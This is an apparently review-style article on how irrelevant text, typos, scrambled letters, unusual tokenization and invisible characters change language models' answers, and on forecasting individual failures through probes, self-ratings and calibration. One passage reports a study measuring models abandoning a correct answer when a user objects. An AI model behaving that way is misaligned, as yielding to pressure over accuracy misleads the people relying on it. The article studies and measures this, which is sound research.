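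Telling models to reason as thoroughly as possible didn't prevent the shortening. Inserting "Wait, let's check everything again" at the end of Gemma's reasoning on olympiad problems raised its accuracy slightly, from 67.0% to 68.3%. When the researchers removed the Shakespeare text before inserting the same sentence, accuracy reached 71.8%, close to the 72.7% it scored without any added text. So the plays made the checking less effective as well as shorter.

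### The effect of training

Zhang and colleagues also tested small open models on MMLU with texts of 1,000 tokens. They read the probability of the correct option directly from each model, which removes sampling noise. Both measures rose during the pretraining of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish versions from throughout training. Some increase is natural, because a model that is only guessing has few correct answers to lose. But later fine-tuning on example answers raised both measures substantially, while accuracy changed only modestly.

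Fine-tuning also raised both accuracy and worst-tenth loss in other models. Gemma 4 12B's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, and its worst-tenth loss rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, while its worst-tenth loss rose from 13.7 to 21.3 points. Greater confidence could explain part of the increase in loss, because if a fine-tuned model puts nearly all its probability on one option, a change in its first choice moves the measured probability further.

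Fine-tuning can also change which questions the irrelevant text affects. In Gemma, the text's effects on individual questions before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.01, so a developer couldn't use the questions affected in one version to predict which would be affected in the next.

### Why irrelevant text might help as well as harm

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, traced how irrelevant text lowers the score of a correct answer inside open models. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When a sentence about computers came before "The capital of Germany is", some heads drew partly on that sentence. Their contribution to "Berlin" fell, mainly because they carried less information from the question; the sentence about computers didn't count against "Berlin" directly. Stopping about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total,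 from drawing on the irrelevant text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks.

This explains losses better than gains. Added text can improve answers by hinting at the kind of answer required, but random letters contain no such hint. In an example of a useful hint from *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football", but its top answers included "Spanish" when a sentence about the language of Russia came first.

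Irrelevant text could also bias answers in a consistent direction. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images and finds that irrelevant text usually makes them say "yes" less often. This corrects some answers that should be "no" but makes others wrong that should be "yes". If these changes roughly cancelled out, many answers could change while the average stayed about the same, although accuracy generally fell in those tests.

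Meaningless text can even raise the average. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) inserted long strings of characters such as slashes before math problems, and all six models they tested improved on MATH-500, by 0.3 to 2.6 points. They traced this to a shift in values inside the network and got similar improvements by making the shift directly, without adding text. The effect depends on the string's length, type and position, so some of the gain may come from choosing a string that happened to work well.

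### How closely pseudo-words resemble real use

Zhang and colleagues chose random letters so that the added text would contain no useful information, but few people put pages of random letters in front of a question. The researchers then tested GPT-5.4 with random real tokens, web pages, and conversations in which it had already answered 20 other questions. All of these also changed individual answers. The conversations, which are probably the closest to ordinary use, produced the largest average absolute change.

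Different kinds of irrelevant text affected only partly overlapping sets of questions. Changes under different kinds of text had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. For a small OLMo model, with no sampling noise, the correlation was 0.70. Results with pseudo-words therefore give some indication of which questions other irrelevant text will affect, but they can't replace a test with the kind of text the model will receive in use.

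In practice, distracting text often resembles the information a model needs, which can sharply lower average accuracy. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested whether small open models could find a code in a long text, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time. When the filler consisted of similar sentences about codes, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. But some of those sentences gave the river a different code, so they weren't strictly irrelevant. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens without such contradictions, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher.

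The position of the text may matter too. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the information in a problem and the question about it. With 30,000 spaces as filler, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, while a Gemini model gained 6.2. Filler in the middle of a problem separates parts the model has to combine, whereas text before the problem leaves them together.

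More realistically, a search tool may return documents that are on the right topic but don't contain the answer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that such documents lowered a new model's scores on factual questions by 30 to 40% of their original value. Training the model on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%. Yang, Huang and colleagues also found that training with strong distractions helped, including on math problems unlike those in the training data (*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, 2025).

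Some models ignore irrelevant text on easier tasks. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) adds irrelevant rules to short logic problems. Several models still scored 100% with 128 of these rules, so their individual answers were stable too.

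## What happens as the text of a question is damaged more and more

Unlike irrelevant text, typos, missing accents and scrambled letters damage the question itself. When the damage is mild, adding more generally lowers average scores. When it is severe, some models perform better than most people would, others fail almost completely, and in a few cases average scores rise again as the damage increases.

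### Small margins and mild damage

Chance plays almost no part in the French test by Yu and colleagues. Instead of having the models write out answers, the researchers took the option to which each model gave the highest probability, so a rerun would give the same result apart from tiny numerical differences. The heavy version of each question adds a few more errors to the light one.

Accuracy on the 3,360 test questions fell by less than 2 percentage points in every model. Yu and colleagues report gains as well as losses, and the gains made up for roughly half to three quarters of the losses. The researchers also took the answers that each model originally got right, sorted them by margin, and divided them into four equal groups. These are the results for the heavy version:

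| Model | Losses | Gains | Net change | Loss rate, smallest-margin quarter | Loss rate, other three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 115 | 55 | −60 | 15.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90 | 46 | −44 | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79 | 56 | −23 | 10.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 178 | 133 | −45 | 21.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 116 | 77 | −39 | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90 | 69 | −21 | 11.8% | 0.6% |

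Gemma-3-4B also lost a noticeable share of answers in the second quarter. With light damage, the models lost 7 to 16% of the answers in the quarter with the smallest margins and at most 2% of the rest.

Damage to the text usually shifts the model's probabilities only slightly, so it mostly changes answers when the top two options are close. Suppose a model gives the right option 45% and the next best 40%, so the right option is 1.125 times as likely. If a few typos multiply that ratio by 0.8, it falls to 0.9 and the model's answer changes. On a question where the model is split 90% to 5%, the same shift lowers the ratio from 18 to 14.4, and the answer stays the same.

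Whether a model keeps a right answer also depends on the size of the shift. For Qwen3-8B, heavy damage typically divided the ratio between the right option and its closest rival by about 1.1 across all questions, but by about 3.1 on questions where its answer changed from right to wrong. Even in the quarter with the smallest margins, about 84% of its right answers stayed right.

Damage can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. In all six models, the share of wrong answers that became right (6 to 11%) was larger than the share of right answers that became wrong (3 to 8%). This fits the finding by Dutta and colleagues that margins tend to be smaller when a model is wrong. Scores still fell because the models started with many more right answers than wrong ones.

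Extra errors sometimes raised accuracy, so not every question has a fixed threshold of damage beyond which the model fails. On questions about the most plausible continuation of a story, Gemma-3-27B scored 85.0% on the original text, 80.0% with light typos and 81.9% with heavy ones. There were 160 of these questions, so at least three answers that were wrong with light typos were right with heavy ones.

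Correcting the spelling restores some correct answers but loses others. When the researchers ran a spelling corrector on the heavily altered questions, Qwen3-8B regained 83 correct answers but lost 52 others, and Gemma-3-27B regained 64 but lost 56.

The models could evidently still get information from many of the damaged words. When the researchers deleted those words instead of leaving them misspelled, the right option did worse on average in all six models.

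### Reading scrambled words

GPT-4 provided the first striking evidence that a model could read badly damaged text. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) shuffled the letters within each word, turning "Jon Rahm won" into "oJn amRh wno", and asked several models to restore the original sentences. They used news from March to August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorised.

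The researchers measured the damage by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. GPT-4's corrections reduced this distance by about 95%, even when all the letters within each word had been shuffled.

The models also had to answer questions about the scrambled news. Since a model can sometimes answer correctly without reading the text, the researchers measured how much of the benefit of reading it remained:

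share kept = (accuracy with scrambled text − accuracy with random letters) / (accuracy with original text − accuracy with random letters)

If a model scores 90% with the original text, 84% with scrambled text and 40% with random letters, it keeps 44 of the 50 points it would lose with random letters, or 88%. By this measure, GPT-4 kept 87.8%.

Other models of the time did nearly as well when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, but much worse when all the letters moved. On a set of algebra problems, scrambling the letters in every word of the question lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 52.8% to 29.9%, but GPT-4's only from 66.9% to 64.2%. Cao and colleagues couldn't explain the difference because they had no access to either model's internals.

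### The same text in different tokens

Shuffling letters also changes how the software divides the text into tokens. A common word like "cat" is normally a single token, but a scrambled word usually breaks into several unfamiliar pieces. Researchers can isolate this effect by keeping the text the same and changing only how it is divided, for example by giving the model "cat" as "c", "a" and "t".

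Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, did this on 20 benchmarks. The table shows how much of its usual score each model kept on average:

| Model | Random division | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Scores generally fell as the pieces became smaller, but some ways of dividing the text raised them. Llama normally receives the digits of a long number in groups of three from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do when they write 1,000,000, its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Dividing programs into single characters raised its score for describing what the programs do from 68.6% to 82.9%.

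Models acquire much of this robustness late in training. After pretraining alone, they often replied with misspelled nonsense when the text was split into single characters, though their replies sometimes showed that they had understood the question. Fine-tuning on instructions and responses largely fixed this. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models treat unusual tokens like spelling mistakes. A pretrained model continues a text in the same style, including its mistakes, while a fine-tuned model has learned to reply fluently however the instruction is written.

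This robustness is weaker outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three models in 27 languages. On average, dividing the text into tokens at random lowered scores by 10 to 24% of their original value, and dividing it into single characters lowered them by 16 to 41%. Scores generally fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces.

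A similar pattern appeared among individual science questions in English. Among questions with the same outcome under the normal division into tokens, one extra token per word was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of a correct answer under an unusual division. This is only a correlation. Words that take many tokens also tend to be rare, and questions with rare words may have smaller margins to begin with.

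### Rebuilding words inside the model

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how models understand text split into single characters. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token. The researchers compared these lists with the ones the model uses to represent whole tokens. They counted an original token as recovered if it was among the five best matches for any character in the question. At the best layer, the three models recovered between 51% and 97% of the original tokens.

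This alone doesn't show that the models use the rebuilt words. Removing the part of each character's list that pointed towards its word lowered accuracy substantially when done from the early layers onwards, but hardly at all when started in later layers. Preventing the letters of a word from exchanging information in the early layers also reduced both recovery and accuracy. Together, these experiments are fairly strong evidence that models rebuild words early on and then reason with them.

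The share of tokens a model recovers doesn't explain why some models cope better than others. On a set of easy science questions, Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% of the tokens but its accuracy fell by 35.8 points, while Qwen2.5-7B recovered 54% and lost only 2.3 points. Timing may be part of the reason, since Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers, and the others it recovered appeared too late to make much difference.

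### An invisible character after every letter

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, wanted to make it harder to cheat in online exams. They inserted one to three invisible characters after every visible character, including spaces and punctuation. The text looks normal on screen, but anyone who copies it into a chatbot copies the hidden characters too. With one insertion, "the" becomes six tokens, and every second one is noise. The researchers tested this on GSM8K, the set of school math problems, with the following accuracy in percent:

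| Model | No insertions | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |

The four models score within two points of each other on the clean text, and the one with the lowest score is the most robust. Nobody could have guessed this from the clean scores alone.

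Most of the difficulty comes from the noise rather than the single-character tokens. Without reasoning, Qwen3-30B scored 94.1% on normal text, 91.4% on the same text split into single characters, and 43.4% with one invisible character added after each. Llama-3.1-70B fell further, scoring 93.6%, 88.3% and 10.0% in the same three conditions.

Models sometimes begin their answer by writing out a clean copy of the question. With one insertion and no reasoning mode, Qwen3-30B's answers divided as follows:

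| What the model wrote first | Share of answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate copy of the question | 22.4% | 93% |
| A copy with errors or omissions | 44.9% | 28% |
| No copy | 32.7% | 33% |

The questions that were easiest to copy may also have been the easiest to solve, so this comparison doesn't prove that copying helps. A direct test by Zhuo and colleagues gives better evidence. Telling the model to remove the meaningless characters first raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing it one worked example of doing so raised it to 78.8%. The same example raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 10.0% to 50.8%. The example helped much less with three insertions, and Qwen3-30B still scored only 8.5%.

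The models don't seem to clean up the text by mechanically skipping every second character. They write the cleaned-up copy in whole words, and they do worse on longer texts, though that rule would work equally well at any length. When the researchers put a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem and added noise to both, Qwen3-30B's accuracy with reasoning fell from 57.5% to 22.3%. The same introduction without noise didn't lower accuracy.

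Regular noise is also easier for models to handle. Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% when the inserted characters were all identical and about 2% when they were drawn at random from a set of 256. Varying the number of insertions between zero and two lowered the score more than inserting exactly one each time, though the average number of insertions was the same.

In one experiment, adding less noise lowered the score more. Qwen3-30B scored 3.2% when one letter "A" was inserted after each character, and higher when two were inserted. The tokenizer often merged a single "A" with the neighbouring letters into a misleading token. When the researchers forced every character to be its own token, one "A" was no longer worse than two.

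### Curves that fall and rise again

Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, found a broader reversal when they inserted spaces into the gaps between characters within words. They measured perturbation strength as the share of these gaps they filled, and tested eleven levels from 0 (normal text) to 1 (every gap filled).

In the main task, a model receives a document and a second copy with about a tenth of the lines missing, and has to list the missing lines. The score, called F1, penalises both missed lines and false reports:

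F1 = 2 × lines correctly reported / (lines reported + lines actually missing)

For example, if 10 lines are missing and the model reports 8, of which 6 are right, its score is 12/18, or 0.67. The researchers used 300 documents, 100 each of legal contracts, code changes, and math problems with solutions. They damaged each document with three random patterns of spaces.

Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku did worst at moderate levels of damage and partly recovered when spaces separated all the letters. The effect was weaker when the task was to find added lines, though Claude's score on the math documents still fell from about 0.95 to 0.75 and then rose again.

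At first, adding a few spaces to the code improved all three models' scores, perhaps by breaking up long names such as getUserByEmailAndPassword.

The three other models showed no clear U-shape. Grok-4.1-Fast's performance mostly declined, and Qwen3-Plus's was erratic. DeepSeek-V3 did poorly throughout and produced almost no usable answers on fully separated legal text.

### Testing the two-regime explanation

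Tong and colleagues propose that the models read in two ways. They recognise familiar words when the text is nearly normal, and work from individual characters when it is fully separated. In between, some words are intact and others are in irregular pieces, so neither way works well.

This idea is appealing partly because maximum damage is perfectly regular. A 13-letter word like "international" has 12 gaps, so there are 4,096 ways to place spaces in it. At strength 0 or 1, only one is possible, while at 0.5 all are equally likely. The model therefore receives each word in one form at either end of the scale and in many forms in the middle.

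Three worked examples in the prompt didn't remove the U-shape for Gemini on legal documents, which suggests that the problem isn't a misunderstanding of the task. Extra spaces or tabs between words had little effect, so the damage has to be inside words to matter much.

They also tried a more regular pattern, with a space only after the first letter of a word. This largely removed the recovery on contracts and math and steadily raised scores on code. They conclude that irregular damage causes the dip. But this pattern puts at most one space in each word, so the text never reaches full separation, where the recovery occurred. A fairer test would compare regular and irregular patterns with the same number of spaces.

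Another prediction was that the dip would come near the level of damage where the mix of tokens was most varied. The variety did rise and then fall, but it peaked before performance reached its lowest point. Tong and colleagues consider this consistent with a transition between two ways of reading, though the evidence would be stronger if the two points had coincided. They measured the variety with GPT-4's tokenizer for all three models, but Gemini and Claude may divide the text differently.

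The effect depends on the task. When the models solved 500 single math problems, Gemini's accuracy still followed a clear U-shape, but GPT-5.2 and Claude got nearly everything right at every level of damage. Gemini must therefore have solved some problems at full separation that it failed at moderate damage. Finding a missing line requires a precise comparison of two long texts, while a damaged word in a short math problem is easier to guess from context.

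Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's scores on legal documents without removing the dip, and didn't consistently help Gemini. The evidence for two ways of reading is indirect, because the researchers couldn't examine the internal workings of these commercial models. The word-recovery experiments show that other models can rebuild words from characters, but not that they switch between two ways of reading as damage increases.

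### How the choice of scale shapes a curve

A curve can also change direction or steepness because of how the researcher defines the steps. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered 100 school math problems in seven ways and arranged the results on a ladder of five steps. Average accuracy fell only gently up to the fourth step and then dropped sharply:

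| Model | Original questions | Fifth step |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 41% |
| Phi4-mini | 72% | 41% |

One of the seven kinds of change makes the question unanswerable, so the right response is to point out the problem instead of giving a number. Its five steps are different types of unanswerable question, in no particular order of strength. The first leaves out essential information, and the models handled it correctly 92 to 95% of the time. The fifth rests on an impossible premise, and the three commercial models handled it correctly only 7 or 8% of the time. When they failed, they usually did the arithmetic anyway. These low scores help make it look as if the models tolerate damage up to a point and then collapse.

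Suppose a third of the tests at the fifth step have an impossible premise, and a model gets 8% of those and 95% of the others right. Its average is 66%, even though the other changes did it almost no harm. If the researcher had listed the same five types in the opposite order, the sharp drop would have moved to the first step. (Conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore the question, also contributed to the real drop at the fifth step.)

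For most of the other kinds of change, Golsefid assigned the step from the difference between the original and altered text:

severity = 1 − 2 × matching characters / combined length of both texts

Adding 100 characters of harmless padding to a 100-character question gives a severity of 1 − 200/300, or 0.33, while a few typos in the most important word would give a value close to zero. The boundaries between steps also differ between kinds of change, so the third step of rewording and the third step of padding may involve different amounts of change.

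The ranking of the models depends on the kind of damage as well as the amount, so the results for each kind are more informative than the overall curve. Golsefid defines a collapse point as the first step at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's score on the original questions. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash never collapsed under rewording, typos, new formatting, irrelevant sentences or padding. Phi4-mini collapsed at the second step of typos and similar noise, which never caused GPT-4o-mini to collapse. But GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the first step of irrelevant sentences and the third step of padding, while Phi4-mini, generally the weaker model, did not collapse on either.

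### Why visible damage is a poor guide

People judge damage by how hard the text is to read, but a model receives the text as a sequence of tokens. Invisible characters can make an easy question almost impossible for a model, while GPT-4 could restore sentences that look like gibberish to people.

Token counts don't reliably predict how much damaged text will hurt a model's performance. Inserting two letters produced more tokens than inserting one but did less harm, and smaller tokens made some tasks easier. The effect also depends on what the model learned in training, how regular the damage is, whether the task requires exact wording, and how large the model's margin was on that question. An evaluator can make a scale for one kind of damage and one model, but has no reason to expect it to work for other kinds of damage or other models.

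Very few studies follow the same question through many levels of damage with repeated runs at each level. Yu and colleagues tested only two levels. Golsefid ran the original questions three times but each altered question only once. Tong and colleagues tested eleven levels, but they generally used a different pattern of spaces in each of the three runs at a level, so they can't separate the effect of a particular pattern from chance. One reason such studies are rare is the number of requests they need. Tong and colleagues' main experiments took about 29,700 requests, and collecting 20 responses to each would have taken nearly 600,000.

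Wong, Tennyson and colleagues (2026) came closer to this design in *CME-SpectrumBench*, but they damaged data instead of words. They gave models large tables of numbers from simulated physics experiments and asked them to extract quantities such as an energy. They prepared each of 38 kinds of question at five levels of noise or blurring, and collected several responses to each. Scores generally fell as the noise increased, but no single type of curve fitted the decline. On one question, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer barely followed the correct curve with clean data, followed it better with 10% noise, and was almost random with 40%.

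To test damaged words, an evaluator could use one fixed sequence of edits for each question, as in the French test, and run the model repeatedly after every few edits to estimate its probability of success. If an answer went from right to wrong and back again, these runs would show whether the extra damage had really helped or the answer was right by chance.

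## How far failures on single inputs can be predicted

Measuring how often a model gets a question right requires running the question many times and having someone who can check the answers. A person deciding whether to trust a model with one question would prefer a forecast. Researchers have tried to forecast failures from the text of the question, from the model's internal state as it processes the question, and by asking the model itself. Most of these forecasts beat guessing but miss many failures.

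### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated chances match how often the model is right. For example, the model should get 80% right of the questions that the forecaster gives an 80% chance. Discrimination is the ability to tell the questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong. If a model's accuracy is 80%, a forecaster who gives every question an 80% chance is perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts don't help anyone choose which answers to check.

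A forecaster can also be badly calibrated but still perfectly separate the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong, for example by giving every question in the first group a 40% chance of success and every question in the second a 30% chance.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and forecasting 80% every time gives 0.5, the same as random guessing. The AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it doesn't measure calibration.

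The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. If 80% of answers are right, forecasting 80% every time gives a score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

### The ceiling on forecasts of a single run

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the best possible forecast of a single run is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, unless the forecaster also knows the random draws. When p is 0.5, the forecast is no better than a coin toss.

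The best possible Brier score is the average of p(1 − p), the term that measures chance variation within questions. This table shows how well someone could forecast single runs if they knew every success probability exactly:

| Success probabilities | Brier score when always stating the average | Best possible Brier score | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every question | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
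| 0.9 on half, 0.7 on half | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1 on four fifths, 0 on one fifth | 0.16 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the second row, 56% of the successes but only 25% of the failures come from the easier half. A randomly chosen success therefore has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure 42% of the time, and the same forecast 47% of the time. Counting ties as half gives 0.42 + 0.47/2, or 0.66.

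An AUROC of 0.66 could be the highest achievable or a sign of a poor forecaster, and finding out which requires running the same questions repeatedly. At temperature 0, the highest achievable AUROC is close to 1 because nearly every outcome is repeatable.

### Reading the model's internal state

A model's activations are the numbers it holds for each token at each layer. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict success from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything.

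They first had each model answer the training questions several times, then fitted the weights to the results. For comparison, they also made forecasts from the words in the question and from its length. These are the AUROCs for math problems, averaged over three datasets:

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, temperature 0 | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
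| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, temperature 0 | 80.9% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, temperature 0 | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The gpt-oss-20b rows are for the most common of five answers. The probe usually did clearly better than the simpler methods, though question length was a better predictor for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The probes had less of an advantage on programming tasks. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe scored 0.91, while a method using only the words in the task scored 0.86.

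The decline with more reasoning is less certain than it appears in the table. One of the three datasets, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, and gpt-oss-20b got 28 of them right at high reasoning. If the datasets count equally, a third of the final 0.64 depends on how the probe ranked two failures. Better evidence comes from 2,975 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a set of school contests, where the rank correlation between the probe's forecasts and the model's success rates fell from 0.58 at low reasoning to 0.40 at high. Some of this drop could still be noise, because the researchers estimated each success rate from only five attempts, too few to distinguish well between questions the model nearly always gets right.

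Replacing the linear formula with a small neural network raised the AUROC at high reasoning from 0.64 to 0.76, which suggests that the activations still held useful information in a more complicated form. But on the AMC problems, the same kind of network did much worse than the linear probe, with a correlation of 0.11. The outcome may be harder to forecast before a long chain of reasoning because it depends on thousands of tokens that the model hasn't written yet.

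Even imperfect forecasts can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to send each problem to one of five combinations of model and reasoning level, weighing its predicted chance of success against the cost. On the MATH benchmark, this method matched the 92% accuracy of the best option at about 70% lower cost.

### Asking the model for a forecast

A simpler method is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, did this with 1,140 Python programming tasks. They asked the model for its chance of success as a percentage before it attempted each task, then had it do the task in a separate conversation. They turned reasoning off so that the model couldn't solve the task in its hidden reasoning before giving a forecast.

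Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed at them. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this ranking, although the Claude models improved from one version to the next.

In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine programming contracts in a row, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for a wrong one. Each model could complete half of its contracts, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the contracts and its profits rose, although its AUROC didn't improve.

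This shows why calibration matters even when the main aim is to separate the tasks a model can do from those it can't. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of success to every task it can do and 80% to every task it can't. With a cut-off of 50%, it accepts all the contracts and breaks even, whereas a cut-off of 85% would earn the maximum profit from the same forecasts. The contracts were easier to tell apart than ordinary tasks, because Barkan and colleagues built them from tasks that either all or none of the models in their original set had solved.

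Starting the work didn't reliably improve the forecasts. In a third experiment, ten models repaired real software and gave a new forecast after every step. Only four had a significantly higher AUROC after finishing than after the first step, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

Asking models to rate something other than their confidence may help predict their failures. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models do 38 kinds of task and rate their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. The best rating for each model predicted failures better than confidence did, by about 7 to 10 AUROC points on average. Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results inflates this gain, but effort did add predictive information beyond confidence in every model. Effort was most useful for reasoning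 tasks, while ability and confidence were more useful for recalling facts. Models mostly gave these ratings after answering, so the ratings are better suited to deciding which answers to check than which questions to ask.

A model's forecast may also contain little knowledge of that particular model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They compared the predictions with measured rates in groups of situations, such as questions on one school subject. These are the average correlations over nine evaluations:

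| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

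The models' answers therefore seem to reflect general knowledge of how AI systems behave. These are predictions of rates, so they don't directly show how well a model can forecast a single answer.

### The probabilities of the words in the prompt

A model also assigns a probability to each token of the prompt. Surprisal measures how unexpected a token is. It is the training loss calculated with base-2 logarithms, so a token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) tested whether unusual patterns of surprisal and related measures can predict when a model will misread its input. The tests used five datasets of idioms, metaphors and similar expressions, where the model mostly has to decide whether a phrase is literal or figurative.

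For each of seven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a classifier was trained to detect errors from these measures. Its F1 score falls with both missed failures and false alarms. On the idioms, the classifier scored 50.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 27.6% for Qwen2.5-14B when it had separate measurements for the idiom and the words around it. The same kind of classifier scored zero for both models when given the average log probability of the prompt's tokens instead.

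For the smallest models, the scores look much better but mean less. Several methods, including the simple ones, scored exactly 98.9% for Llama-3.2-1B on one dataset. A forecaster who predicts failure every time gets

F1 = 2 × error rate / (1 + error rate)

Predicting failure on every question would score 98.9% if the model is wrong on about 98% of them. The identical scores therefore probably come from predicting failure almost every time, which doesn't require telling failures from successes. On the idioms, the simple measure also did about as well as the new ones for this model. The method adds most for larger models, but it misses many of their failures or raises many false alarms.

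### Confidence in predictions about individuals

In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) asked four models to predict outcomes, such as whether a person has diabetes, from descriptions of people and things taken from 31 tables of data. The researchers used the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers.

These probabilities were poorly calibrated. On a typical dataset, they differed from the real frequencies by about 24 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 17 for Llama-3.1-8B. They were often consistently too high or consistently too low.

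On many datasets, answers with probabilities near 0 or 1 were still more likely to be right. The AUROC for using this confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9 across datasets. An AUROC below 0.5 means that more confident answers tend to be wrong more often. Confidence was most informative on tasks the model was already good at, so it is least useful for warning users about errors on tasks the model does poorly.

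Good performance on one task is a poor guide to performance on another, even within the same table. When Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini predict columns from multiple datasets, only 19% of the variation in its performance was between datasets, and the rest was between columns of the same dataset. How widely the model's probabilities varied from person to person was a better guide. This variation can be measured without knowing the correct answers, and when it was low, the model often couldn't tell people apart.

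The limit on how well errors can be predicted is lower in these tasks than in a math test. Two people with identical records can have different outcomes, so some errors would be unforeseeable even if the model always gave the same output for the same input.

### Whether human difficulty helps

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether several families of models met people's expectation that a model that solves hard problems will also solve easy ones. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but even the larger and more heavily trained versions had no range of easy questions on which a user could count on them to make no mistakes. In a companion document, they collected similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though hand-picked examples can't show how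 common such failures are. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest.

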